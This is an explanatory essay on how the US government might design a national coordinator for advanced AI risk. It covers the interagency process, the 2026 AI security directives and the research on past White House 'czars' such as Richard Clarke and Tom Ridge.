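# Designing an effective national coordinator for advanced AI risk

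## What a national coordinator does and why AI risk calls for one

A national coordinator is an official whose job is to align the work of several government departments on a shared problem, without running any of those departments. American presidents have appointed coordinators for problems including drugs, cybersecurity and pandemics, and newspapers tend to call them czars. The idea is now being applied to advanced AI risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI models through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Responsibility for that risk is split among at least half a dozen departments.

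Departments hold most of the power in the US executive branch. Congress gives legal authority by statute to particular officers, usually department heads, and appropriates money department by department. For example, the Secretary of Commerce can restrict exports because a statute allows it. A White House adviser who wants to stop an export has to persuade the Secretary, or persuade the president to press the Secretary. Advisers have only the authority that the president delegates to them or that a statute grants to their office, and many have no such statute. One witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2009 that officials who take on a czar's role may develop and coordinate policy without constitutional difficulty. The witness added that problems could arise if these officials claimed authority that neither belonged to their office nor was properly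 delegated to them.

The title "czar" sounds grander than "coordinator", but it has no legal meaning and is a poor guide to the job. Pfiffner (2009), in *Presidential use of White House "Czars"*, told the Senate that the word has no generally accepted definition in American government, and that journalists use it loosely for anyone who seems to be in charge of a policy area. Political scientists generally use it more narrowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors*, to mean policy coordination from the White House or an appointee's intense focus on one very large issue. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, at the head of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta's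 *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) used the label in its headline, but the label does not establish whether Clayton can move funds or overrule a cabinet secretary.

### From a working group to the president

Coordinators usually sit in the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of agencies that serve the president directly. The EOP dates from 1939 (Relyea, 2008, *The Executive Office of the President*). One of its oldest parts is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's annual budget proposal, oversees the agencies and helps steer the president's policy agenda (Riccard and Brass, 2023, *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*). OMB also reviews major regulations. A department that wants more money next year must first persuade OMB, which gives OMB leverage over departments that few coordinators have.

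The National Security Council (NSC), also in the EOP, is the president's forum for security decisions. Its staff runs most of the meetings in which departments work out shared security policy. Officials call this the interagency process, and it runs through a hierarchy of committees. Trump set out his version in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), but the Congressional Research Service (2017) had already described the same three committees at the start of his first term.

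In a hypothetical but plausible dispute, a developer is about to release a model that finds software flaws better than any earlier model. Commerce officials want to keep foreign nationals from using it. Treasury officials want banks, including their foreign staff, to have it immediately so they can patch their systems before someone attacks them.

The question starts in a policy coordination committee. A member of the NSC staff chairs it, and the departments send officials at roughly the assistant secretary level. If they agree, the matter can end there. Otherwise it goes to the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet under the principal deputy national security advisor. The deputies may settle it or prepare it for the Principals Committee, where cabinet secretaries meet under the national security advisor. Agreement at that level requires every voting attendee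 to back the same option or formally abstain. One formal objection from a voting member sends the question to the full NSC, which the president chairs.

Commerce has no regular seat on this ladder. Trump's 2025 list of NSC members omits the Secretary of Commerce, and the list of regular deputies omits the Commerce deputy, so one of the two parties to the dispute attends only if the chair invites it. Both lists also omit the National Cyber Director, and the Director of National Intelligence attends without a vote. The ladder can also be avoided. Where a statute gives a decision to one secretary, the principals can deal with it without involving the president, and the memorandum does not remove the secretary's legal power to go ahead and sign.

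### What a coordinator is not

Three other kinds of body turn up in arguments about AI, and people often run them together with a coordinator.

A lead agency does the work with its own staff and money, while other agencies support it. Treasury is the lead agency for the government's new clearinghouse for AI-discovered software flaws. It can run the clearinghouse, but it can't direct the Pentagon, and it has its own departmental interests.

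A regulator makes binding decisions about private companies under a statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department unit that administers export controls, is one. It can forbid a sale. (The Federal Trade Commission is another, despite its name.)

An advisory commission studies a problem, makes recommendations and then closes. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. It published its final report and shut down in 2021, leaving others to decide what to do with its recommendations.

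The National Cyber Director, a post created in 2021, is a coordinator whose office advises, convenes and reviews across the government while the agencies keep the operational work. A coordinator therefore can't substitute for a regulator. If no agency has the legal power to make a developer test a model, appointing a coordinator won't create that power.

### One model, many departments

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that the same skill that lets a bank or hospital find and patch a flaw also lets an attacker freeze payments or shut the hospital down. This one capability therefore concerned Treasury (banks), Homeland Security (hospitals and utilities), the National Security Agency (classified networks), Justice (criminal hackers)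 and Commerce (foreign users). Much of the relevant knowledge was elsewhere. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the testing agreements with developers, and the Energy Department's national laboratories had the supercomputers and the weapons scientists.

The list of agencies involved also changes, which may be the better argument for a coordinator over a lead agency. Horizon's June 2026 survey, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, notes that Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. Treasury became central because the models happened to become dangerous in cybersecurity, and banks are an obvious target. Some people expect biology to be next, though many are skeptical. If biology is next, a lead agency chosen for its knowledge of banking will be the wrong one, and the White House will have to choose again in the middle of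 the emergency.

### Who holds what in late 2026

Two presidential documents divide up most of the new work. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about cyber defense. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a companion issued three days later, is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence use quickly and securely.

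Trump's order gave Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives speeding up the defense of civilian federal systems, and gave Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse. Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework around it. Under that framework, a developer can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The Office of Management and Budget was to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities, the Office of Personnel Management was to expand cyber hiring, and the Attorney General was to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI.

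Under NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence leads collection and analysis on foreign AI. NSA's AI Security Center is to help willing companies protect their models from theft and copying. The president's science adviser and OMB draw up a plan for computing power, the Energy Department develops AI for national security missions, and the personnel office starts a reserve of outside experts.

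Horizon places technical people in federal offices and was recruiting for a new fellowship when it published its survey, so it has some reason to stress shortages. Still, its account of who does what closely matches the two documents. The entries below on biosecurity, finance and incident response describe the situation as of June.

| Function | Who holds it | Task in the June 2026 documents |
|---|---|---|
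| Testing models with developers | CAISI, in Commerce, through voluntary agreements | Its parent agency advises on the benchmark and framework; Commerce has no task in NSPM-11 |
| Classified cyber evaluation | NSA, with Treasury and CISA | Build the benchmark; the NSA Director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security, in Commerce | None |
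| Infrastructure protection | CISA, across 16 sectors | Issue directives and widen access to defensive tools; Treasury runs the clearinghouse |
| Biosecurity | No clear lead; CAISI's testing mandate includes biology, and Energy's weapons laboratories have deep expertise | None in the public text |
| Financial stability | Treasury | No separate task; Treasury's cyber tasks bear on it |
| Incident response | FBI investigates intrusions, CISA defends civilian systems, Treasury coordinates for the financial sector | NSPM-11 has a definition of "AI incident response" but its public text assigns the job to nobody |

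Testing involves more agencies than any other job. CAISI has tested models since the Biden administration, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that CAISI had announced new testing agreements and then been told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. NSA now has the cyber benchmark. NSPM-11 adds a "test range" and another set of testing methods, which NSA and the Director of National Intelligence write for national security systems. These are officially different jobs, but the same few hundred specialists could probably do any of them, and no single official decides who tests what.

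The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes NSA's role because the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the work. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious this problem is. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

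The real dispute over export control was much like the hypothetical one. On June 12, ten days after the order and seven weeks before the benchmark was due, Commerce's export bureau directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable 5. This was the most forceful action of the month, though the order had given Commerce only a consulting role on testing, as the Brennan Center noted. The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export law is a strained fit for this use, and the administration had itself rescinded, in May 2025, the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the control list.

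The problem in infrastructure protection is that responsibilities have grown while the staff has shrunk. CISA lost about a third of its people in a year and by June was on its third acting director. The Brennan Center adds that the White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by a further $700 million, and doubts that Treasury has the expertise to fill the gap. CISA still answered the order with a directive that gives civilian agencies three days to deal with their highest-risk vulnerabilities. But a coordinator who assigns CISA more work would need to know whether it has enough staff left to do it.

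The public directives leave some AI risks uncovered. The order's benchmark covers only hacking. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, but not to the Secretary of Health and Human Services or the Secretary of Commerce, and its public text does not mention biology. In that memorandum, "AI incident response" means recovering from failures, data loss or attacks affecting AI systems, which is much narrower than responding to harm that an AI system causes elsewhere. The memorandum has agencies sponsor research on keeping their own AI controllable, but no agency has been publicly assigned to respond if a private developer loses control of a model. The classified annex may fill some of these gaps, but outsiders cannot tell.

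A coordinator could plausibly fix much of this. It could decide the order in which CAISI and NSA test a model, make Commerce wait for a result or explain why it can't, and assign incident response to a named agency. Other gaps are beyond any coordinator's power to fix. The order rules out reading its framework as a mandatory licensing scheme, and a legal analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. If the 30 days run out while NSA is still worried, the developer can apparently release the model, and only Congress can change that.

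### The case for doing without one

The White House says the present arrangement works. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston told Axios that AI policy is "a whole-of-government effort" in which the entire administration works closely together. There are serious reasons to think a coordinator would make things worse.

A new coordinator initially adds another layer of review. NSPM-11's joint strategy for managing AI risk already has to pass four White House offices before publication: the science adviser, OMB, the National Cyber Director and the National Security Advisor. Adding a fifth reviewer would not obviously speed up the process, and delay is a serious problem with a 30-day window on each model. A coordinator who replaced some of those reviewers might help, but offices rarely give up their review role voluntarily.

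The older worry is that a coordinator would not be accountable. Senator Robert Byrd warned President Obama in a 2009 letter that White House staff easily gather power at the expense of cabinet secretaries and Congress. The Wilson Center's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge*, which reports Byrd's letter, explains that executive privilege shields advisers who never went through Senate confirmation from having to disclose anything to Congress. An essay at the History News Network argues that such officials often direct agencies' spending and regulatory decisions. If an AI czar directed an agency's decision and a bad model release followed, the cabinet secretary could blame the czar, who could decline to testify.

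Critics also say the opposite, that the appointment is for show. They say the president names someone, the problem looks taken care of, and the departments carry on as before. These two complaints are about different designs, since one person can hardly be both a figurehead and a usurper. One can check whether a given coordinator is a figurehead by looking at whether agendas, decisions, spending or agency action changed because of the coordinator, and whether the office outlasted its first patron.

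When nobody has the job of settling disputes between departments, the outcome depends on who reaches the president first or which secretary signs first. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March 2026, reportedly persuaded Trump to hold back the June order until a 90-day review window was cut to 30 days. Commerce's action against Anthropic apparently began with a tip from another company. Both decisions may have been right, but if these accounts are accurate, neither shows much sign of a process that presented all the departments' positions to the president together.

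That is a fair argument for making someone responsible for bringing the whole dispute to the president, but it doesn't show that a coordinator would succeed. Sacks could have gone around a coordinator about as easily as around the departments, and he had already given up the czar's title by then.

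## What studies of czars can and cannot show

Whether a coordinator had any influence depends on what would have happened without one. The political scientist Paul Light defined influence in 1984 as "an advisor's ability to change outcomes from what they would have been". *Public Management in Political Institutions* (Villalobos, Vaughn and Cohen, 2014), a study of White House chiefs of staff, starts from that definition. Nobody can observe the same government both with and without the official, so an outsider can only look for the traces that an influential coordinator would probably leave.

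### The influence test

A workable test has five indicators: items the coordinator put on the agenda, disputes won against a department, money moved, agency deadlines met, and survival into the next administration.

All of these measures need a baseline. A coordinator who gets AI-designed pathogens onto the deputies' agenda deserves credit if no department was going to raise the subject, but deserves little if the Energy Department had already asked for the meeting. A coordinator wins a dispute when a department has taken a position and then gives way. Counting these wins can mislead in both directions, because some coordinators pick only easy fights, and departments that expect to lose may give in before anyone records a dispute. A coordinator has moved money if a department changes its budget request after the coordinator objects, but not if the coordinator merely adds up what the departments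 already planned to spend. Deadlines are the easiest to check, but if Treasury formed its AI clearinghouse on time, that wouldn't prove that anyone in the White House had hurried it along.

Whether an office survives is harder to interpret as evidence of its success. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews regulations, was highly controversial when President Reagan set up the modern review system in 1981, but both parties now accept it. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of an essay by the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige, he concludes that reforms last only when someone invests in an organization over many years. Some jobs should end, though, such as that of John Koskinen, whom the Congressional Research Service lists among past czars. President Clinton appointed him in 1998 to chair a council on the Year 2000 computer problem, and the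 job was going to end soon after January 1, 2000, however well he did it. Advanced AI risk has no such end date, so survival should count for more in judging an AI coordinator, provided the next president keeps the staff as well as the title.

### Who counts as a czar

The studies disagree about whom they are studying, and this affects what anyone can learn from them.

Sollenberger and Rozell's *The President's Czars* indexes czars from 1919 to 2011, with the executive order and any statute behind each one. According to *All the President's Czars*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, they define a czar as an executive branch official whom the Senate has not confirmed and who has "final decision-making authority" over policies, budgets or rules. They find no czars under Presidents Ford or Carter. A second review, from the Hoover Institution, reports their later counts as three posts under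 Reagan, two each under George H. W. Bush and Clinton, eight under George W. Bush and twenty under Obama.

That definition suits the book's constitutional argument but is a poor starting point for studying influence. It includes only officials with final authority, so it leaves out the weak czars needed for comparison with strong ones. It also excludes Senate-confirmed officers, except those to whom the president gives extra duties that no statute authorizes, so it cannot show whether confirmation helps. Pfiffner ran into the same difficulty in the 2009 Senate testimony, defining czars as White House staff without Senate confirmation and then citing the drug czar, whom the Senate does confirm, as an example of their mixed success.

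*Czars in the White House* (Vaughn and Villalobos, 2015) comes closer to a comparative study of coordinators. It covers the energy czars, the drug czar, Clinton's AIDS czar, George W. Bush's czars after the September 11 attacks, and Obama's White House staff. It treats czars as a management tool that presidents use when partisan conflict and the complexity of the government get in their way. Both books predate the National Cyber Director, so neither covers the closest existing model for an AI coordinator.

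British research covers far more cases, but most of these people did a rather different job, equivalent to a one-member advisory commission in the United States. Levitt and Solesbury, of King's College London, identified over 260 "tsars" whom ministers appointed between May 1997 and July 2012. According to a summary posted at NYU, ministers appointed 3 a year under the first New Labour government and 43 a year under the coalition that took office in 2010. Levitt and Solesbury define a tsar as someone from outside government whom a minister publicly appoints to give expert advice. Most work part-time and finish within a year. The Institute for Government's *"Tsars" in their eyes* notes that the group ranges from a drugs tsar with executive powers to people who conducted a single review.

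The same researchers found that the tsars' advice often had an effect, and that ministers liked how fast and cheap it was. But ministers mostly chose people they already knew or knew of, so some ministers presumably heard advice they already agreed with. About a fifth of the tsars published no report, and the Cabinet Office kept no central record of the appointments, so the government didn't know how many tsars it had and couldn't judge which of them had worked.

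### What the studies found

Assessments of American czars range from mixed to negative. In *The Policy Czar Debate*, Vaughn and Villalobos (2012) found about as many successes as failures among Obama's czars, but judged that the political and organizational drawbacks had outweighed the benefits. Sollenberger and Rozell conclude that czars have generally not made the executive branch more effective. The Congressional Research Service quotes one scholar who thinks czars generally fail to solve the problems presidents give them and another who thinks they sometimes achieve real success, without endorsing either view.

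We can learn little about design from these averages. Czars would succeed half the time if budget power decided everything and half of them had it, but also if success were a matter of even chance. To judge whether czars help, we would also need to compare their results with similar problems that had no czar, which may have gone worse.

The most careful statistical work is about where presidents have their bills written, a slightly different subject from czars. *Managing the President's Program* (Rudalevige 2002) identifies 2,796 messages in which presidents from Truman to Clinton asked Congress for legislation between 1949 and 1996. The book takes a random sample of nearly 400, reconstructs how each came about, and places it on a scale from written mainly in the departments to written mainly in the White House. It then uses ordered probit, a form of regression for ranked outcomes, to find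 out what moved a proposal toward the White House end.

Rudalevige found that presidents centralized when an issue was new, when it cut across departments, or when the proposal would reorganize the government. He found little sign that they centralize more with every decade, which many scholars had assumed. Advanced AI risk is new and cuts across departments, so on this evidence the White House would probably take charge of it whatever anyone recommended.

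A companion analysis found that centralized proposals did worse in Congress, even after controlling for party strength, the president's popularity, the complexity of the bill and several other factors. One example is the Clinton health plan of 1993, which never became law. A White House task force of some five hundred people drew it up, and the aide in charge controlled what the cabinet knew. Eisenhower's 1958 proposal for NASA is an exception. His science adviser drafted it with hardly any chance for the Pentagon to comment, and it passed. Rudalevige also notes that presidents tend to centralize work on problems that Congress handles badly anyway, because its committees protect their jurisdictions much as departments do. Statistical controls only partly correct for this. Still, the result should worry anyone whose plan for an AI coordinator depends on a new statute drafted inside the White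 House.

Villalobos, Vaughn and Cohen measured influence more directly, by mailing questionnaires to 776 former officials of the Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations. The 198 who replied rated ten chiefs of staff, scoring their influence from one to seven. A chief's relationship with the president mattered most. Moving from the worst relationship to the best raised the predicted chance that officials saw the chief as influential by about 23 percentage points. A more hierarchical White House and a more visible chief each raised it by about 16 points, and good relations with Congress by about 10. How far the chief embraced the job of coordinating made no significant difference.

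Villalobos and colleagues warn that they measured perceptions, and that cause and effect could run either way. Each respondent also rated both the chief's influence and the chief's relationship with the president, and an official who thought a chief was powerful probably assumed the president was fond of him. Ten chiefs under three presidents is a small sample, even with many people rating each chief. And a chief of staff controls who gets in to see the president, which few coordinators do. The study is moderate evidence that the president's backing matters, but weak evidence about everything else in a coordinator's job.

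### Four explanations for the same record

People who have held these jobs tend to explain their results by what they had or lacked. Government Executive interviewed three of them for *Three Former Policy Czars Offer Advice for Ebola Point Man Ron Klain* (2014). Tom Ridge, the homeland security czar after September 11, put the president's involvement and control of money first, saying "it's tough to coordinate without a checkbook." Admiral Thad Allen, who ran the federal response to Hurricane Katrina on the Gulf Coast and later to the BP oil spill, talked about who has legal authority over whom. Kristine Gebbie, Clinton's first AIDS czar, thought the job would have been clearer to someone who knew Washington better.

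Vaughn's *Why an Ebola Czar Might Be Just What the Doctor Ordered* (Brookings) argues that a czar's success depends as much on the president as on the appointee, and that czars are typically more powerful when the president wanted one than when Congress demanded one. If so, an AI coordinator that Congress forces on a reluctant president would probably be weak.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What else could explain that evidence |
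|---|---|---|
| Formal powers | After the 2010 spill, a federal contingency plan let Allen direct BP. In Katrina, federal officials at first had no command over state and local ones. | State authority stops three miles offshore, so the spill was also an easier problem to take charge of. |
| Presidential backing | Pfiffner holds that a staffer's decisions weigh only what the president's support makes them weigh. The chief of staff survey agrees. | Presidents may back people who are already doing well. |
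| Personal skill | Brookings advises presidents to choose czars who have both managed organizations and know the subject. | Able people can hold out for jobs that the president cares about. |
| Nature of the problem | Rudalevige finds that new and cross-cutting issues go to the White House. | This explains who gets the work, and doesn't show that they do it well. |

These explanations can all be true at once, which is the main reason they are hard to separate. A crisis gets the president's attention, which attracts a capable appointee, who asks for powers before accepting. By the time anyone measures the coordinator's influence, all four causes are present.

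### Why "predict" is a strong word

There are too few cases to show whether a certain feature predicts influence, and so whether adding it to a weak office would make the office stronger. Suppose a coordinator's job has five features (access to the president, legal basis, budget power, staff, and power to settle disputes), each either present or absent. That gives 32 possible combinations. Sollenberger and Rozell's counts from Reagan to Obama total 35 posts, 20 of them under one president. Even ignoring that their definition fixes some of these features in advance, an even spread would put only about one post in each combination. The actual spread is far from even, because presidents grant several features together and grant the most to posts dealing with problems they already care about.

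The cases of Gebbie and Ridge illustrate the problem. Gebbie started in 1993 with little direction beyond a request for a weekly report. The White House was cutting its own staff, so she had to borrow people from other agencies, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which had wanted the czar in-house, helped grudgingly. She served one year. Ridge started in 2001 with a desk across the hall from the Oval Office, and President Bush had the budget director and the chief of staff work closely with him. Early on, Ridge had the health secretary, FBI officials and others stand behind him in the Roosevelt Room to show the public that he was now the main White House source on terrorist threats.

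These two cases can't establish that an AI coordinator should have an office near the president and help from OMB, though that may well be good advice. Bush gave Ridge those things because the country had just been attacked. Clinton's White House, by Gebbie's account, saw AIDS as a distraction from its health plan and perhaps a political danger, and left her alone once her appointment had kept a campaign promise. An office across the hall from the Oval Office would have put her closer to a president who was focused on other things. Being nearby might have won him over in time, but comparing the two cases can't show whether it would have, because the president, the problem, the public alarm, the office, the budget help and the staff all differed between them.

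On the influence test, someone working only from these interviews might rank Gebbie above Ridge. Gebbie told Government Executive that she got every cabinet agency to start an AIDS education program for its employees and negotiated the clarification of a couple of issues, including one about Pentagon research funds. In the same article, Ridge talks mainly about where he sat, who helped him and who spoke to the press. The ranking is probably wrong, and it would come from scoring former czars on what they happened to mention to a reporter. Survival doesn't settle the comparison either. Ridge went on to become the first Secretary of Homeland Security, which could mean that the coordinator did so well that the job grew into a department, or that coordination had turned out not to be enough.

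### Power without testimony

The complaint that czars are unaccountable is separate from the question of whether they are effective. Sollenberger and Rozell ask whether czars fit a constitution under which the Senate confirms officers and Congress oversees them, and conclude that presidents should stop appointing czars. They deliberately set aside what helps a president succeed. Saiger (2011), in *Obama's "Czars" for Domestic Policy and the Law of the White House Staff*, also treats czars as a legal question.

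The worry is easiest to see where a czar made real decisions. An example in the Hoover Institution's review is Steven Rattner, Obama's "auto czar", who set the terms of the Chrysler and General Motors bailouts. In the reviewer's hostile account, those terms broke with long-standing bankruptcy rules and favored the autoworkers' union. Whatever the merits of the terms, the Senate had not voted on whether Rattner should set them. The Wilson Center reports that the administration declined to send a witness to an October 2009 Senate subcommittee hearing on whether czars were legal.

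Pfiffner replies that the president is responsible for what the White House staff do and answers to Congress and the public for it. Congress can summon the cabinet secretaries who legally carry out the decisions, and it can change the law or cut off funding. He also argues that the president's aides deserve the same confidentiality as senators' aides and Supreme Court clerks. Congress has cut off funding before. According to the Congressional Research Service, appropriations acts for 2012 and 2014 barred spending on the salaries and expenses of four posts, including the White House coordinators for health reform and for energy and climate change. The administration answered that the president may take advice from whomever he likes in the executive branch. Law & Liberty makes a related argument against Sollenberger and Rozell, that it is strange to blame only the president if Congress could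 stop the practice and chooses not to.

Pfiffner's reply is convincing for staff who only give advice, but less so for a coordinator who makes decisions in practice. Pfiffner concedes that there is cause for concern if White House staff are implementing policy. Questioning the secretary doesn't help much if the secretary can blame the czar. This is in tension with the influence test, because the objection gets stronger as an unconfirmed coordinator wins more disputes. The stakes are fairly high for AI, since the decisions could include whether a company may release a model, based on partly classified evidence. Senate confirmation and a duty to testify would meet most of the objection.

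### What a better study would need

A better study would start with disputes and deadlines, and only then look at the czars. It could follow Rudalevige's method of listing all the cases, drawing a sample and tracing what happened in each. A researcher could list every deadline that presidents have set for agencies on drugs, cybersecurity and AI, including those from periods when nobody was coordinating, and check which the agencies met. Each coordinator would then provide dozens of observations, though not independent ones, and the data would include failures from the start.

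The study would also need one feature to change while the president stayed the same. A few historical cases come close. In one, Nixon appointed John Love to run energy policy in 1973 and then replaced him with William Simon, whom Vaughn considers the more effective of the two. Simon may have been better at the job, but the president's backing and the urgency of the problem had changed too. According to an encyclopedia entry on doc.surf, Nixon told the cabinet that Simon would have "absolute authority" in his area, and Simon put his mandatory fuel allocation program in place at the height of the Arab oil embargo.

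Clinton's chiefs of staff offer a slightly better comparison. In 1994 Clinton replaced Thomas McLarty, a lifelong friend from outside Washington, with his budget director, Leon Panetta, who ended the long, open-ended meetings in the Oval Office. The job and the president were the same, but the results were visibly different. But Clinton had just spent a year and a half reading about his own indecision in the newspapers, and may have been readier to let a chief of staff limit his meetings.

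Changes that the president didn't choose would be more informative. If Congress gives an existing coordinator a new budget power in the middle of a term, the president's interest in the subject probably hasn't changed at the same time. If illness leaves the post empty, the office keeps its legal powers but loses the person, which helps separate their effects. The funding bans might also be useful, except that Congress presumably aimed them at czars it opposed.

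Villalobos and colleagues recommend that later surveys include more cabinet members and their deputies. That seems right, since departments that lost a dispute are likely to remember it differently from the coordinator who won. For AI risk, researchers need not wait for memoirs, because whoever chairs the meetings could record each department's position before a dispute over a model began and which departments had changed position by the end. If the White House released these records, researchers would have more usable cases within a couple of years than they have from several decades of czars.

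## Reporting line and access to the president

When people in Washington call a coordinator close to the president, they may mean that the coordinator reports to the president, holds a high rank, sits in cabinet-level meetings, or spends time with him. Any of these can be true without the others, and they work in different ways.

The reporting line is the formal chain of command. A coordinator's boss decides whether to pass a proposal up to the president, and can use their own standing to support it. The line fails when the boss leaves, or when the coordinator has two bosses who want different things.

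Rank is the coordinator's grade in the White House hierarchy, where policy staff may be special assistants, deputy assistants or, at the top, assistants to the president. Dean Ball, who advised on AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 2025, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave shortly after leaving, that being an assistant to the president matters because there are few of them. He had expected to need a promotion to special assistant but found that nobody cared.

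A seat in cabinet-level meetings lets a coordinator hear the departments' positions and contest them. A coordinator with a vote can also force a question up to the president, not just argue. Even a voting seat helps little if nobody schedules the meeting or the real discussion happens elsewhere. Ball says that officials sometimes classify a discussion to keep people out of the room, so an AI coordinator would need high security clearances to take part.

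Time with the president helps an adviser mostly because it leads others to expect the president to take the adviser's side, which makes a cabinet secretary more likely to give way. But the secretary may see the president just as often, and many of the adviser's meetings with the president may be about other subjects.

### Clarke under two presidents

In May 1998, President Clinton created the first White House cyber coordinator post, the National Coordinator for Security, Infrastructure Protection and Counter-Terrorism, through *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63). He gave the job to Richard Clarke, a career civil servant on the NSC staff. Clarke reported to Clinton through the national security adviser and was a full member of deputies' and principals' meetings on infrastructure. He could advise on departments' budgets but could not direct the departments. They lent him the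 staff who were to write a national plan.

Clarke's real position was stronger than this. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 staff statement *National Policy Coordination* covers his counterterrorism work, which left a much better record than his cyber work. The interagency group he chaired formally reported to the deputies, but in practice it went straight to the principals, because Clinton took his most sensitive decisions on terrorism to a "Small Group" of cabinet officers, and Clarke was in it. Several of those officers wanted him fired, but Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, said he kept him because "I wanted a pile driver."

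This access helped most in an emergency. Late in 1999, Jordanian authorities discovered a plot to attack tourists at the turn of the millennium, and a US customs agent caught a man bringing explosives in from Canada. Clarke's group met constantly. The principals met almost daily for nearly a month and pressed their own agencies to act. For a short time, the FBI told the NSC staff about its domestic investigations, which it rarely did otherwise. In cybersecurity, according to Daniel (2020), in *The Case for a National Cyber Director*, PDD-63 prompted companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, industry bodies that pool warnings about attacks.

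Clarke had much less success getting the principals to agree with him. In 1998 he circulated a plan for destroying al Qaeda that included a continuing military campaign. The principals decided against the campaign, and later had little or no memory of the plan as a formal document. Clarke also could not change the CIA's budget. He and OMB had worked out a way to analyze counterterrorism spending across the government, but the CIA's budget went through separate procedures. CIA officials told the 9/11 Commission that Clarke kept promising them more budget support but never delivered it.

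In 2001 the Bush administration kept Clarke and his core staff, but Condoleezza Rice, the new national security adviser, and her deputy Stephen Hadley now had his group report to the deputies. Clarke could still attend principals' meetings on terrorism and go directly to Rice on operations, but he considered the change a demotion. He never briefed President Bush on counterterrorism before September 11, though he did brief him on cybersecurity. Rice pointed out that Bush heard about terrorism every morning from the Director of Central Intelligence.

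Clarke's case is about as close as the history of coordinators comes to an experiment, because his reporting line was lowered while the official, his staff and the threat stayed the same. He asked for an early principals' meeting on al Qaeda on January 25, and the principals held their first on September 4. The lower reporting line therefore coincided with a delay of more than seven months.

But Clarke's access was not the only thing that changed. There was also a new president, and Hadley blamed the pace partly on the time it took to get new officials confirmed. The deputies met seven times between April and September 10 on al Qaeda and the region. The administration also proposed a 27 percent increase in the CIA's counterterrorism spending, although Clarke had less access than he'd had under Clinton, when he failed to get the agency more money. The evidence suggests that access to the principals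 affected how soon they discussed his subject, but had much less effect on what they decided.

In October 2001, Clarke became Special Advisor to the President for Cyberspace Security and chairman of a new board on critical infrastructure. The White House (2001) called the special advisor the president's principal adviser on the subject, but had him report to both the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser. *Critical Infrastructure Protection in the Information Age* (White House, 2001), the order that set up the board, allowed Clarke to propose policies and recommend budgets. The director of OMB remained responsible for the security of civilian agencies' computers, and the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence for that of their own systems. Officials from other agencies chaired the board's ten standing committees.

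The board's main product was a national strategy for securing cyberspace, which it finished in early 2003. By then much of its work was moving to the new Department of Homeland Security. Clarke resigned in February, and an order of February 28 dissolved the board and his post, according to The IT Law Wiki. His deputy and successor, Howard Schmidt, left that spring. Route Fifty's *People on the Move* (2003) reported that the White House announced no plans to replace either of them. The president of a technology industry association complained to Datamation that cybersecurity was losing visibility in the White House and that shared responsibility for an issue leaves nobody in charge.

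### Promised high, delivered low

The special adviser's post stayed empty for the rest of Bush's presidency. In 2008 the administration nonetheless began the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a large set of programs to protect government networks. This suggests that the government can act on cyber policy without a czar.

During his 2008 campaign, Barack Obama promised to appoint a National Cyber Advisor "who will report directly to me", in a speech quoted by CERIAS (2009), Purdue University's computer security center. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed an assistant to the president with a new office in the Executive Office of the President. As president, Obama asked Melissa Hathaway, the acting senior director for cyberspace on the National Security Council staff, to review cyberspace policy in 60 days. CSIS (2009) compared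 its proposals with her results in a chart. According to the chart, her review included "No new office" and an adviser of undecided rank instead of an assistant to the president.

Hathaway's review made 24 recommendations, but she could not settle who would carry them out. On May 29 Obama announced that he would choose a coordinator himself and promised that person "regular access to me". The coordinator would belong to the staffs of both the NSC and the National Economic Council. *Promises, Promises* (Baldor, 2009) reported that officials had spent six weeks arguing over how much power the job should have, and that agencies did not want to give up decisions about their own software and networks. Lawrence Summers, the president's economic adviser, insisted that the coordinator also report to him, according to a Wall Street Journal account that appears in Greenemeier's *Obama chooses Howard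 Schmidt to coordinate national cybersecurity*. Hathaway left in August.

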